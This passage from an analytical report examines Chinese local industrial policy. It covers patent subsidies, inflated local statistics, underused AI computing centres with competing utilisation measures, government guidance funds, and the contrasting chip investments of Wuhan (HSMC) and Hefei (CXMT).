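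The China National Intellectual Property Administration (2021), the country's patent office, made a similar criticism in a January 2021 notice, saying that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators". It ordered local governments to end subsidies for filing patents by June 2021 and for obtaining them by 2025 (China IP Law Update, 2021). A later notice required them to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

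Local governments seem to have been slow to comply. In January 2026, after the deadline, the patent office's deputy head, Rui Wenbiao, said officials were still working towards eliminating subsidies completely, according to excerpts in National Law Review's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026). Rui also said that nine government departments had told officials not to use patent numbers as the main criterion for decisions such as certifying enterprises, which suggests that the practice had continued.

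Dubious applications have become less common but persist. The patent office investigated 597,000 "irregular" applications in 2024, about 10 per cent of all filings, down from 815,000 in 2021, National Law Review reports. The share was again roughly 10 per cent in 2025.

The number of patents granted has fallen, though the steepest drop was partly a matter of timing. Grants of invention patents, which undergo the most demanding examination, fell by almost 29 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to National Law Review's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025). They fell by only about 7 per cent over the whole year, to 972,000, so grants in the second half must have been roughly a sixth higher than a year earlier. Grants of utility models, which protect smaller technical improvements, fell in both halves of the year. They were down 22 per cent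 in the first half and 27 per cent over the whole year, after the patent office began to examine them more strictly.

Beijing still sets a patent target, but the target is now for "high-value" invention patents. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for more than 22 of them per 10,000 people, up from 16 at the end of 2025, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA July 2026 Press Conference* (2026). The category includes inventions that also have patents abroad, which are harder to mass-produce because a firm has to pay foreign fees and satisfy foreign examiners. But local officials who chased earlier patent targets can chase this one too, for example by paying the foreign fees.

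Official figures are of little use for measuring AI patents in particular. Xinhua's *New-generation information technology accounts for 16.5 pct of China's total valid invention* (2026) gives the share of valid invention patents that fall in a group of technologies including AI, the internet, cloud computing and big data. Even a count limited to AI would mix recent patents with those from the years of heavy subsidies, because an invention patent can stay in force for 20 years. A large total is good evidence that Chinese firms and universities do a lot of AI work and file many patents on it, but poor evidence that their inventions are better than those of a country that files fewer.

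The patent office points to the share of firms' invention patents in industrial use, which rose from 44.9 per cent in 2020 to 53.3 per cent in 2024, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *China vigorously pursues transformation, industrialization of patents*. The increase is consistent with an improvement in patent quality since the subsidy cuts began, but the figures come from the agency responsible for improving quality. Nearly half of these patents were still not in industrial use in 2024.

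Ang judges the policy by whether a few real champions emerge, and does not regard the waste as proof that it failed. Asia Global Institute's *China's Innovation Drive* (2026) quotes her calling it "spray and pray", an approach that produces enormous output and many failures. That may be a reasonable way to run an industrial policy, but it makes the total number of patents, firms or projects a poor measure of what the policy has achieved.

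### Local output figures

Local governments have inflated their economic output in similar ways. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares provincial figures with the national totals from the National Bureau of Statistics. From the mid-2000s, the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5 per cent more than the national figure. On the production side, the whole excess was in industry. On the spending side, it was in investment, which in 2016 exceeded the national figure by about 13 per cent of GDP, while local and national figures for consumption matched almost exactly. Officials inflated industry and investment because their superiors rewarded them for growth and investment.

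Local statistics offices formally belonged to the national bureau, but local governments funded them and promoted their staff. The national bureau knew this biased the figures and used its own data to correct them. According to the study, its corrections were about right until 2007 or 2008. After that, local figures became less accurate and the corrections did not keep up. The researchers estimated that GDP growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points lower than the official rate.

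In 2012 the bureau tried to bypass local offices by having firms enter their figures directly into a national database. Some local governments responded by pressuring the firms. According to Caixin Global's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018), authorities in Kailu county in Inner Mongolia had offered rewards to companies that reported altered figures, and inspectors found false data at about 35 firms there. In Lingang, part of Tianjin, firms had inflated some figures 56-fold.

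The bureau has continued to inspect local data and expose offenders. After it found violations in several cities in 2020 and 2021, authorities in Hebei province punished 45 officials in Xingtai over "seriously inaccurate" figures for industrial output, investment and trade, according to Reuters' *China punishes officials for falsifying data*. In January 2024, the bureau called fraud the biggest form of corruption in statistics and admitted that the practice had persisted despite its efforts, Malay Mail (2024) reported.

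The newest evidence comes from the National Audit Office, whose 2026 report found that 21 provinces and municipalities had inflated their fiscal revenue by a combined 60 billion yuan the year before, according to Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026). Nanning, with its circular land payments, was therefore not an isolated case. But the total was only about a third of one per cent of China's annual tax revenue. The auditors also checked 142 companies that local governments use to borrow off the books. Trivium China's *Audit finds widespread manipulation of hidden debt data* (2026) reports that nine of them had left Beijing's list of indebted companies without meeting the conditions. The true figures may be higher, since the auditors could count only what they found, but these findings suggest that many places distort their accounts slightly and few fabricate them entirely.

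### Which figures are harder to fake

Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly distrusted GDP data when he ran Liaoning province and looked instead at electricity generation, rail freight and bank loans. Chen, Chen and colleagues took a similar approach. In one test they replaced official growth in industry, construction and trade with growth in VAT revenue from the same sectors. In another they predicted local GDP from satellite data on night-time light, electricity use, rail cargo, exports, imports and national tax revenue. The two methods gave similar corrections for the provinces, which makes it less likely that either result is due to the choice of method.

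These figures are harder to fake because someone outside the local government also records them, or because faking them costs money. For example, a buyer holds a copy of the seller's VAT invoice, and other countries' customs offices record China's exports as imports. Total local revenue is a weaker check, since a city can inflate it, as Nanning did.

A reported rise in research spending is more credible if the firm's other administrative costs did not fall at the same time and its productivity later improved. It also helps to know how many patents the owners registered abroad or put to use. Even a good indicator becomes less reliable once officials' careers depend on it, so it helps to check several collected by different bodies.

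A province's AI total is harder to check against tax data. The VAT comparison worked because the tax and output data covered the same sectors, whereas AI businesses are spread across manufacturing, software and services.

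## China's local computing centres

China has more than 500 data centres built for AI, which it calls intelligent computing centres. By the most widely quoted estimate, customers used little more than a third of the available chip time in 2025. Yet in 2026 some of the country's leading AI companies turned customers away because they had too few chips.

### From cheap electricity to 2,185 EFLOPS

The build-out began as a way to move data centres closer to cheap power. Beijing launched "East Data, West Compute" in early 2022 and named eight hub regions, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia in the west. Western data centres would handle energy-intensive work that could wait, and eastern ones tasks that needed an instant response. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts the price of solar power as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with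 up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east.

The rush for AI chips came a year later. MIT Technology Review (2025) describes Xiao Li, a property contractor who switched to data centres in 2023, when a single Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI models, could sell for 200,000 yuan on the black market. The industry ministry (MIIT) added to the rush with its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set goals for each year from 2023 to 2025. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, a summary of the magazine's investigation. Just over 150 of them were operating by early 2025.

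Building continued after that, and in the first quarter of 2025 alone, 128 projects had a combined planned investment of more than 430 billion yuan, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). Liu Xihe's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), citing the National Data Administration, reports that by June 2026 more than 500 centres were in use and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction. Such counts are imprecise, and Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), published in July, gives a total of just over 500 for operating, unfinished and planned projects combined. A "centre" can also have from a few hundred to more than 10,000 chips, so the number of centres is a poor guide to capacity.

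Officials prefer to quote total computing power, which has grown quickly:

| Date | EFLOPS | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 246 | All computing |
| June 2025 | 788 | AI computing |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | AI computing |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | AI computing |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | AI computing |

The first figure is from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, as cited in Pan's *China sees glut of AI data centres*. Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry, announced the second, according to Huanqiu (2025). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025. The last two are from Huxiu and from Guo's *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026).

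On these figures, AI capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, but changes in counting may account for some of the growth. The 2024 total covers every kind of computing, yet it is less than a third of the AI total a year later. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on the uses of AI computing centres, specifies that the 788 EFLOPS are at FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 binary digits. A chip can usually do more calculations per second at FP16 than with longer numbers, so totals in different formats are not comparable. The total also doubled between June and December 2025, but the figures for those two dates come from different agencies. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, up 43 per cent on the year, according to Gu.

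### Why local governments wanted them

A city can use a computing centre in ways that it can't use a software start-up. Guancha notes that officials can register the centre as digital infrastructure, put it on the books of a city-owned company, borrow against it and show it to investors. Beijing had asked for computing power that foreign export controls could not cut off. According to Liu Xihe, local officials turned this goal into a construction project with a budget, a rack count and an opening ceremony. Companies that use computing power care about card-hours, reliability and the cost of running a model, and a centre can meet its budget and rack count without doing well on any of these.

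Counties and small towns joined the competition too. Liu counts 458 tenders for AI computing centres in 2024, and Dong'e, a county in Shandong, at one point planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that in July 2026 the authorities pledged 100 billion yuan for a data and computing park, due for completion by 2030, on a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has already opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre, with a capacity of 15 EFLOPS.

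Subsidies followed, first for those building computing centres and then for those using them. The Strategist lists cash, cheap rent, tax breaks and help with housing. Shaanxi, which Beijing had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks, hoping to become one. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, offers computing subsidies and electricity rebates, and its 2 billion yuan guidance fund had disbursed 1.085 billion by June 2026, mostly for power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026).

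Local governments introduced compute vouchers in 2023 to attract customers to their centres. If a voucher covers 30 per cent of the bill, a start-up that rents 1 million yuan of chip time pays 700,000 and the city pays the rest. Vouchers can fill idle machines, but they may only draw customers away from other cities' centres. Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu have offered better terms than poorer cities such as Kunming. The Strategist concludes that the vouchers made the east more attractive, which worked against the aim of moving computing west.

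The vouchers are also small relative to the capacity they support. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them and has a 3 billion yuan fund for computing, AI and related industries. Huxiu puts the running costs of one centre with about 1,000 chips at more than 30 million yuan a year. Hohhot has about 125 EFLOPS of computing power, but its whole voucher budget would not cover the running costs of two such centres.

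In November 2025, according to The Strategist, China began to cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese-made chips, which need more electricity for the same work. The Strategist takes these subsidies as evidence of low demand for the centres, but the evidence is weak because the chips would add to power costs even if every centre were full.

### Five measures of use

Guancha distinguishes five measures of utilisation used in the industry. The table applies them to a hypothetical centre with room for 1,000 chips.

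| Measure | What it counts | In the invented centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | Chips installed, out of those planned | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Machines switched on | Chips running, out of those installed | 720 of 800 | 90% |
| Chip load | Hours in which a running chip is busy | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Effective training output | Useful calculations by a busy chip, out of its rated maximum | 40 of every 100 | 40% |
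| Paid use | Chips that customers pay for, out of those installed | 300 of 800 | 37.5% |

Of the 800 installed chips, 720 are running. These are busy half the time and reach 40 per cent of their maximum speed when busy, so they do the work of 144 chips at full rated speed. That is 18 per cent of what all 800 could do in theory. The manager could still truthfully report 90 per cent utilisation by counting every running chip as used, while a critic could cite the 18 per cent.

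On the strictest measure, CAICT's 2025 report puts good performance at 40 to 50 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Even an excellent centre falls far short of 100 per cent because, when thousands of chips train a model together, they spend much of their time exchanging data, waiting for one another and recovering from faults.

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, argues in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that effective use should be the final test, because a chip may do nothing productive even when a customer has reserved it. That is the right test for a country's AI capacity, but paid use matters more to a city that borrowed to build the centre.

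### How much capacity stands idle

The best-known estimate is that China had about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing available in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent. Commentaries by Liu Xihe and Huxiu both credit these figures to CAICT, but CAICT's April 2026 report on AI computing services, *智能算力服务研究报告*, does not include them. Neither commentary explains which centres the figures cover.

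The 3.8 billion card-hours probably cover only a minority of China's AI chips. One chip can supply 8,760 card-hours a year, so the total corresponds to about 434,000 chips available all year. The Chinese market took more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 alone, according to IDC figures in CAICT's 2025 report. Technology companies probably bought most of the missing chips for their own use. If so, the 36.8 per cent describes computing on offer to outside customers and should not be applied to the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS.

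The second estimate, about 30 per cent, comes from Inspur's AI research institute. Guo dates it to 2025 and describes it as the average utilisation rate of chips in intelligent computing centres. Inspur sells servers, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate idle capacity, but the commentaries that repeat its estimate give no method.

Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud also said in 2026 that average use was below 30 per cent. According to Huxiu, Zhang multiplied a centre's rated computing power by an efficiency factor, for how fast the chips run, and a load factor, for how fully customers occupy them. The averages were 0.6 and 0.5, which gives 0.3. The three estimates measure different things, although Huxiu presents them as independent confirmation of one another. CAICT counted hours, while Zhang also allowed for chips running below their rated speed. If the chips in CAICT's count ran at 0.6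 of their rated speed, its figure of 36.8 per cent would fall to about 22 per cent. Tencent sells cloud computing in competition with local centres, so it has a reason to stress their weaknesses.

A claim that 80 per cent of capacity is idle is less well supported. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces the version in MIT Technology Review to Chinese news outlets, which reported that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were idle. Guancha found a similar figure in a JPMorgan report, which applied it to all of China's data centres. As Guancha points out, this mixes AI centres with ordinary data centres that store files and host websites. New centres are also likely to be emptier than established ones, so a figure for new capacity can't be applied to all capacity.

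Use varies widely between centres. Guo reports that clusters of 10,000 chips or more have generally filled over 70 per cent of their racks but use 25 to 40 per cent of their servers' capacity. Among centres with around 1,000 chips, the best reach 60 to 85 per cent, while most state-owned and western ones reach 25 to 45 per cent and lose money. Guancha cites a centre of this size in a western city that had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30 per cent of the servers in them, or under 15 per cent of the planned capacity. CAICT's 2025 report gives no national average, but it also finds wide variation and says that centres led by local governments and state-owned companies in particular need to improve.

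Guo contrasts the Chinese figures with a vacancy rate of about 1 per cent in North American data centres. But vacancy measures unlet space, and a fully let building can contain idle chips. The comparison shows that operators there find tenants easily, but not that their tenants use the chips three times as intensively.

### Why leading firms ran short

In April 2026 major Chinese AI developers and cloud companies were slowing their services, rationing access and raising prices, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Lü (2026) reported in *模型越大算力越紧* that the start-up Moonshot AI stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to its Kimi assistant in July because demand had nearly reached the limit of its machines. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, which its president, Martin Lau, blamed on a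 shortage of chips, according to Yang (2026) in *算力网系统远比想象复杂*. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers were idle.

These firms could not just move into the empty centres, partly because many have chips that do not suit them. Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running near full capacity, while most of those with chips from smaller brands are idle. The divide is therefore not simply between foreign and Chinese chips. Developers have written most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei has built a fairly complete set of its own tools. A company that moves a model to a lesser-known chip has to rewrite code, test it and accept some loss of speed, and the engineers' time may cost more than the company saves on rent. Pan reported in 2024 that many government-backed centres had tacit orders to favour domestic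 hardware, which left them with machines that many customers did not want.

Better chips are scarce because of US export controls, Beijing's own instructions to firms on what to buy, and limited production at home. Liu Xihe estimates that China's most advanced production line can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Some companies rent computing power in South-East Asia instead, which according to Liu did not break the export rules as of September 2026.

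Cluster size is another obstacle. According to CAICT's 2025 report, training a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. Meta used about 16,000 Nvidia H100s for 54 days to train its Llama 3 model. Ten separate centres with 1,000 chips each can't easily replace one 10,000-chip cluster, because the chips must exchange results constantly. Small centres can adapt existing models to a particular use or run finished ones (inference).

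Many of the centres also serve a market that has changed since officials approved them. Guancha says that in 2023 and 2024 local planners expected a boom in training AI models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, many firms found it cheaper to adapt an existing model than to train their own, and demand moved towards inference. Guo says that a centre usually takes two to three years to build, so one planned for training may open after demand has shifted. Zheng says that capacity is also tight at peak hours and idle at others, with no cheaper off-peak price to spread the load.

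Distance matters more for inference than for training because a user is waiting for the answer. Guo estimates that the west has 32.6 per cent of China's AI computing power but only 11 per cent of demand, while the east has 55.9 per cent of the computing power and 74 per cent of demand. From some places, data takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for controlling a driverless car but may be fast enough for some other uses. CAICT's 2025 report puts the longest tolerable delay at 50 milliseconds for a text chatbot and 200 for generating images, and says that the national hubs can mostly reach one another within 20 milliseconds. Distance is therefore a bigger problem for a remote county than for a well-connected hub.

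Cheap western power is only a modest advantage. A centre with 1,000 chips, each drawing 1 kilowatt including cooling, would save about 2.1 million yuan a year by moving from the most expensive solar power in the east to the cheapest in the west, or around 7 per cent of the running costs Huxiu gives for a centre of that size.

Demand is also concentrated in very few companies. According to CAICT's 2026 report, China's AI services processed about 100 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. Doubao, the model family of TikTok's owner ByteDance, passed 120 trillion a day that month, according to the same report. If the two counts cover the same activity, ByteDance accounts for about 85 per cent of the total. A county's computing centre therefore benefits little from this growth unless one of the largest companies rents it.

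### Waste, or capacity ahead of demand

Liu Xihe attributes the empty racks to a system that rewards construction, and warns that the losses fall on city-owned financing companies that already have heavy debts. Guancha is more hopeful, because efficient producers emerged from overbuilding in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Token use has grown so fast that today's surplus capacity could prove justified in a few years.

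How much idle equipment matters depends largely on whether it keeps its value. Huxiu says that new generations of chips now arrive about every 12 months and that owners may have to write off AI equipment within two years. Guo reports that some high-end chips are still worth 70 per cent of their original price after five years. Both may be right, because owners can sell a scarce chip with good software long after better ones come out. They are unlikely to find buyers that late for unpopular chips, which are the ones that stand idle.

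Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is the strongest case for building early because it has cheap electricity, a supportive local government and a location close to Beijing. Liu lists it with Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia as cities that have attracted companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Apple, and quotes a Goldman Sachs description of Ulanqab as one of Asia-Pacific's largest and fastest-growing AI clusters. Data centres drawing about 1.2 gigawatts were online there in 2025. Liu compares this with 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026 and calls it a tenfold expansion, but the later figure includes planned capacity. The data centres online in 2025 are still substantial and show that western sites can win large customers. Few of the places that built computing centres combine cheap power, proximity to Beijing and large technology companies as tenants.

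Some smaller centres are also heavily used. According to CAICT's 2025 report, Ningbo's centre, on the east coast, has had more than 80 per cent of its capacity in use since it opened in January 2023, with just over 40 user organisations. Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, reached 80 per cent within three months of offering ready-made models for tourism, schools, hospitals and local government. CAICT chose Lichuan as a model case, and its figure may be based on chips reserved rather than chips in use. Still, a small, remote centre can evidently attract users if it offers a service that local organisations want. In Guizhou, by contrast, years of subsidies have not made the province's data centres profitable, according to The Strategist.

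Both explanations therefore fit part of the build-out. Large sites that big companies use look like early investment, while small centres with unpopular chips look like waste, although their buildings and power connections may later be useful for better machines. A new card-hour count for 2026 would help show whether the idle centres are filling. As late as November, *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary on the finance site CNFOL, still gave 36.8 per cent as the current rate.

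### Beijing's corrections

The central government has tried to slow local data centre construction while still expanding the national total. After Xi Jinping criticised the pile-up of local AI projects in 2025, Beijing restated a rule that data centres should reach at least 60 per cent utilisation, The Strategist reports. Beijing also ruled out new large data centres in cities where existing ones run below 50 per cent. Huxiu reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, has since tightened limits on large new centres.

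These rules will have little effect if inspectors use a lenient measure. In the hypothetical centre above, 80 per cent of the racks are full but the chips are busy half the time, so it would pass a 60 per cent test based on full racks and fail one based on chip use. A city could also raise its rack figure by buying chips that nobody needs.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China interprets this as an attempt to regain central control over where capacity goes. Schaefer argues that the state can directly improve the use of existing machines but can do little more to speed up the development of advanced chips. The plan also encourages organisations to rent from public clouds instead of running their own small data centres. CAICT puts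 China's rate of cloud use at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

Beijing's most ambitious correction is a planned national computing network. Under the design in CAICT's 2026 report, each operator would use a standard label to record its chip type, location and how busy its computing power is. Fast links would connect the centres, and software would group different chips into pools that users could rent through a common system. A scheduler would match each job to a suitable pool by price, speed and distance. The industry ministry wants the standards and main platforms in place by 2026 and most public computing power on the network by 2028.

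Linking distant computing centres already works in some cases. According to CAICT's 2025 report, China Unicom trained a model across centres 300 kilometres apart with at least 95 per cent of the efficiency of a single cluster. Shenzhen's platform found capacity in Guizhou for a start-up that needed to train a model. Fang Lei of the computing supplier Jiuzhang told Yang that the yearly rent for a high-speed connection, which could once reach 1 million yuan or more, had fallen to between 200,000 and 300,000 yuan, making it practical to use centres in several regions.

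Combining chips from different makers is harder, and Guo says it still causes a large loss of efficiency. In early 2025, MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) invited companies to develop a system by 2026 that could manage at least five computing centres together, a modest goal for a country with hundreds. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told Yang that the network also has to match each stage of a job with the right kind of computing and storage, and keep the work close enough to its data.

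Reports differ enormously on how much computing power is connected. Huxiu says that the national network has taken in about 70 per cent of AI computing resources. CAICT says in its 2026 report that the national platform has gathered more than 100 EFLOPS, which could be as little as 5 per cent of the March 2026 total. The two figures may describe different systems, or Huxiu's may include centres that are physically connected but cannot yet accept outside work.

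Trade on a local platform can be small. By 2025, Wuxi's platform had brought together 20 computing centres with a combined 3.6 EFLOPS, according to CAICT's 2025 report. It had served 17 companies and handled deals worth 24 million yuan, less than a centre with 1,000 chips costs to run for a year.

Like the centres, the networks have begun to multiply. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) describes separate networks run by telecoms companies, industries and regions, which now need a further layer of common rules to connect them.

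Energy policy still gives Beijing a reason to keep building data centres in the west. According to Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, the energy plan for 2026–2030 treats computing as a source of demand for surplus wind and solar power. Ma also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies outspend China's top four on AI infrastructure by about eight to one, and expects Chinese spending to rise. But a data centre uses much surplus power only when its chips are working, so the energy plan also depends on finding customers.

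## Public investment in chips and AI: Wuhan and Hefei

Many of China's computing centres lack good chips, and local governments are helping to pay for the factories that might make them. They often buy shares in a chipmaker, which is riskier than building a data centre because the shares may be worth nothing if the company fails, though they can be worth many times what the city paid if it succeeds. In 2016 Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, backed a chipmaker that ten years later became the most valuable company on China's mainland stock exchanges. In 2017 Wuhan, the capital of neighbouring Hubei, backed one that never finished its factory.

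### How a guidance fund works

Governments often make these investments through government guidance funds, which are public investment funds meant to draw private capital into favoured industries. A ministry, province or city sets up the fund, announces a target size, pays in part of the money from its budget and looks for other investors to supply the rest. Most sponsors aim to raise 70 to 80 per cent from others, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a CSET study by Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021). A manager, called the general partner, chooses the investments, while investors called limited partners supply money and share the profits or losses. The manager may be a government body, a state-owned investment company or a professional firm. To attract investors, some governments give up part of their own return or agree to absorb other investors' losses.

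Much of the outside money, which Chinese documents call "social capital", comes from state-owned companies and banks rather than private investors. In four provincial funds covered by a 2018 audit in Shandong, the government and provincial state-owned enterprises had supplied about 80 per cent of the capital.

Suppose a city registers a fund of 10 billion yuan and pays in 2 billion. Outside investors add 3 billion, but the manager finds enough promising companies to invest only 2 billion. A newspaper could give the fund's size as 10 billion yuan (registered), 5 billion (paid in) or 2 billion (invested). Tianjin's $15 billion for AI was an announced size, like the 10 billion here.

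Three studies give national totals using data from the research firm Zero2IPO. One is by Luong and her co-authors. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, also draws on interviews with investors. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), combines the Zero2IPO data with two other databases.

| Study | Date of figures | Funds | Registered size (yuan) | Money raised | Money invested |
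|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 trillion | 4.76 trillion yuan | No total |
| Wei and colleagues | End of 2021 | 1,849 | 10.18 trillion | 26% of funds had reached their target | 34% of funds had invested at least once |
| Beraja and colleagues | Mid-2023 | 1,863 | No total | $912 billion, or about 6.5 trillion yuan | The same $912 billion |

By early 2020, the funds had raised 43 per cent of their registered size. The last row is harder to interpret because Beraja and colleagues describe the $912 billion in one place as the funds' total capital and in another as money the funds had invested. They also compare the yearly amount with total US spending on industrial policy, which only works if the funds had invested the money.

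Even the amount raised is uncertain. For 2019, Zero2IPO counted 4 trillion yuan and its rival ChinaVenture counted 2 trillion, according to The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. In Wei and colleagues' data, two-thirds of funds had never invested, but the true share is probably lower because, as they acknowledge, Zero2IPO misses some deals. The National Audit Office sampled 36 funds in 11 provinces and found that 30 had made at least one investment.

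Still, the shortfalls are large, and investors gave Wei and colleagues several reasons for them. The best venture capital firms can raise money elsewhere and dislike the governments' conditions, which usually include investing in a particular place or industry. Governments in rich coastal provinces can arrange up to 70 per cent of a fund's target, while some northern ones supply only 10 per cent and leave the manager to find the rest. Local leaders also move on after a few years, and their successors start new funds because they get little credit for inherited ones.

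When local governments copy one another's investments, good companies become harder to find. Luong and colleagues quote a market research firm's complaint that many regions had set up AI funds although they had few AI companies. A finance official made the same complaint about biotechnology in 2016, and predicted excess capacity within three years if every province invested in it. The main exception to the fundraising problem is the national chip fund, which the central government set up in 2014. Its first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan against a target of 120 billion, although no private investor took part.

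In January 2025 the State Council's General Office issued new guidelines for these funds. Under the guidelines, according to KrASIA's *How will China’s government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?*, governments should stop creating funds merely to lure companies to their area, judge performance over longer periods, give funds more ways to sell their holdings and tolerate some failures. Tolerating failures addresses a problem that Wei and colleagues found, which is that officials announced large funds but hesitated to invest because a loss could bring accusations of mismanaging state assets. But careless officials can also ask for tolerance, so the policy's success depends largely on whether inspectors can distinguish reasonable risks from poorly vetted investments.

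The guidelines came as private investors were leaving the market. In Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over* (2025), the fund manager Xu Qing expected state money to become more dominant as US-dollar funds and private capital withdrew. Chen Wei, who chairs a venture capital firm in Shenzhen, favoured a national parent fund to reduce fragmentation among local ones.

### Wuhan's 128-billion-yuan factory

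In November 2017, local authorities in Wuhan announced a factory for Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC), with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan. They said it would create 50,000 jobs, directly or indirectly, and produce 60 billion yuan of goods a year, according to the South China Morning Post. HSMC planned to make logic chips, which do calculations, using 14- and 7-nanometre technology. Caixin's *Wuhan Gives Up on Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project* (2021) notes that this would have made it one of China's most advanced makers of logic chips.

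ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* calls the people behind the company scammers with high-school educations and rumoured Party backing, who won over a district government "hungry for chip-making glory". They recruited Chiang Shang-yi, a well-known former senior executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as chief executive, and he often appeared in public with officials.

Dongxihu, the district in western Wuhan where the factory was to be built, put in the first 200 million yuan. HSMC's owner, a Beijing company, had promised 1.8 billion, but the South China Morning Post cited corporate records showing that it had not kept that promise. Even if both had paid in full, their 2 billion would have covered less than 2 per cent of the announced investment. ChinaTalk says the district was persuaded to invest billions, which could be right if that includes land, building work or loans as well as shares.

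The district could have seen the warning sign without understanding 7-nanometre chips. As a fellow investor, it could have asked whether the owner's money had arrived and withheld its own until then.

The project's failure started to become public in November 2019, when a Wuhan court froze HSMC's use of 220,000 square metres of land intended for the second phase. TechNode's *HSMC promised China’s first 7 nm chips. It didn’t go well* (2020) reports that construction stopped the next month and that a contractor blamed unpaid wages. In July 2020 the district government admitted that the project had stalled for lack of money. A reporter who visited the site found little more than cranes, dormitories and steel frames, according to KrASIA's *China’s semiconductor drive stalls in Wuhan, exposing gap in hi-tech production capabilities*.

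The district then took over the company. *China’s semiconductor dream takes a hit as local authority takes over ‘nightmare’*, by Leng, reports that Chiang had left by then and called the experience a "nightmare". In February 2021 HSMC asked its remaining 240 employees to resign and told them it had no plan to restart, according to Choi's *"Everyone Resign" China's Semiconductor Ambition Worth 20 Trillion Won Crushed*.

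Press reports then described the entire planned investment of 128 billion yuan as a loss. Peng wrote in *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that the money had "vanished", but HSMC could not pay its builders and had clearly never had most of it. The actual loss was much smaller, and the contractors bore part of it.

The project also affected the district's statistics. The Young Reporter, a student magazine in Hong Kong, found official documents in which Dongxihu blamed a weaker trend in fixed-asset investment on slow progress at individual major projects. One factory of this size can make a district's investment figures look excellent for several years, so officials have a reason not to question it too closely.

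### Hefei's investments

Hefei has invested in BOE, now the world's largest maker of display devices, and in the electric-car company NIO. In 2025 the city produced more than 1.37 million electric and other new-energy vehicles, the most of any Chinese city, according to China Daily's *CXMT's rise seen as success of 'Hefei Model'* (2026). The speech-recognition company iFlytek is also based in Hefei, but it is weaker evidence of the city's skill as an investor because it grew out of a local university, so officials did not have to find it elsewhere. In all, the city has used more than 220 billion yuan of state capital to support projects in new industries, according to Cao's *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan* (2026).

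The most valuable of these investments is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the short-term memory that computers use while they work. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated the market when CXMT started in 2016. Private investors thought the business too risky, so Hefei took an 80 per cent stake in the first phase of a memory-chip project costing 150 billion yuan.

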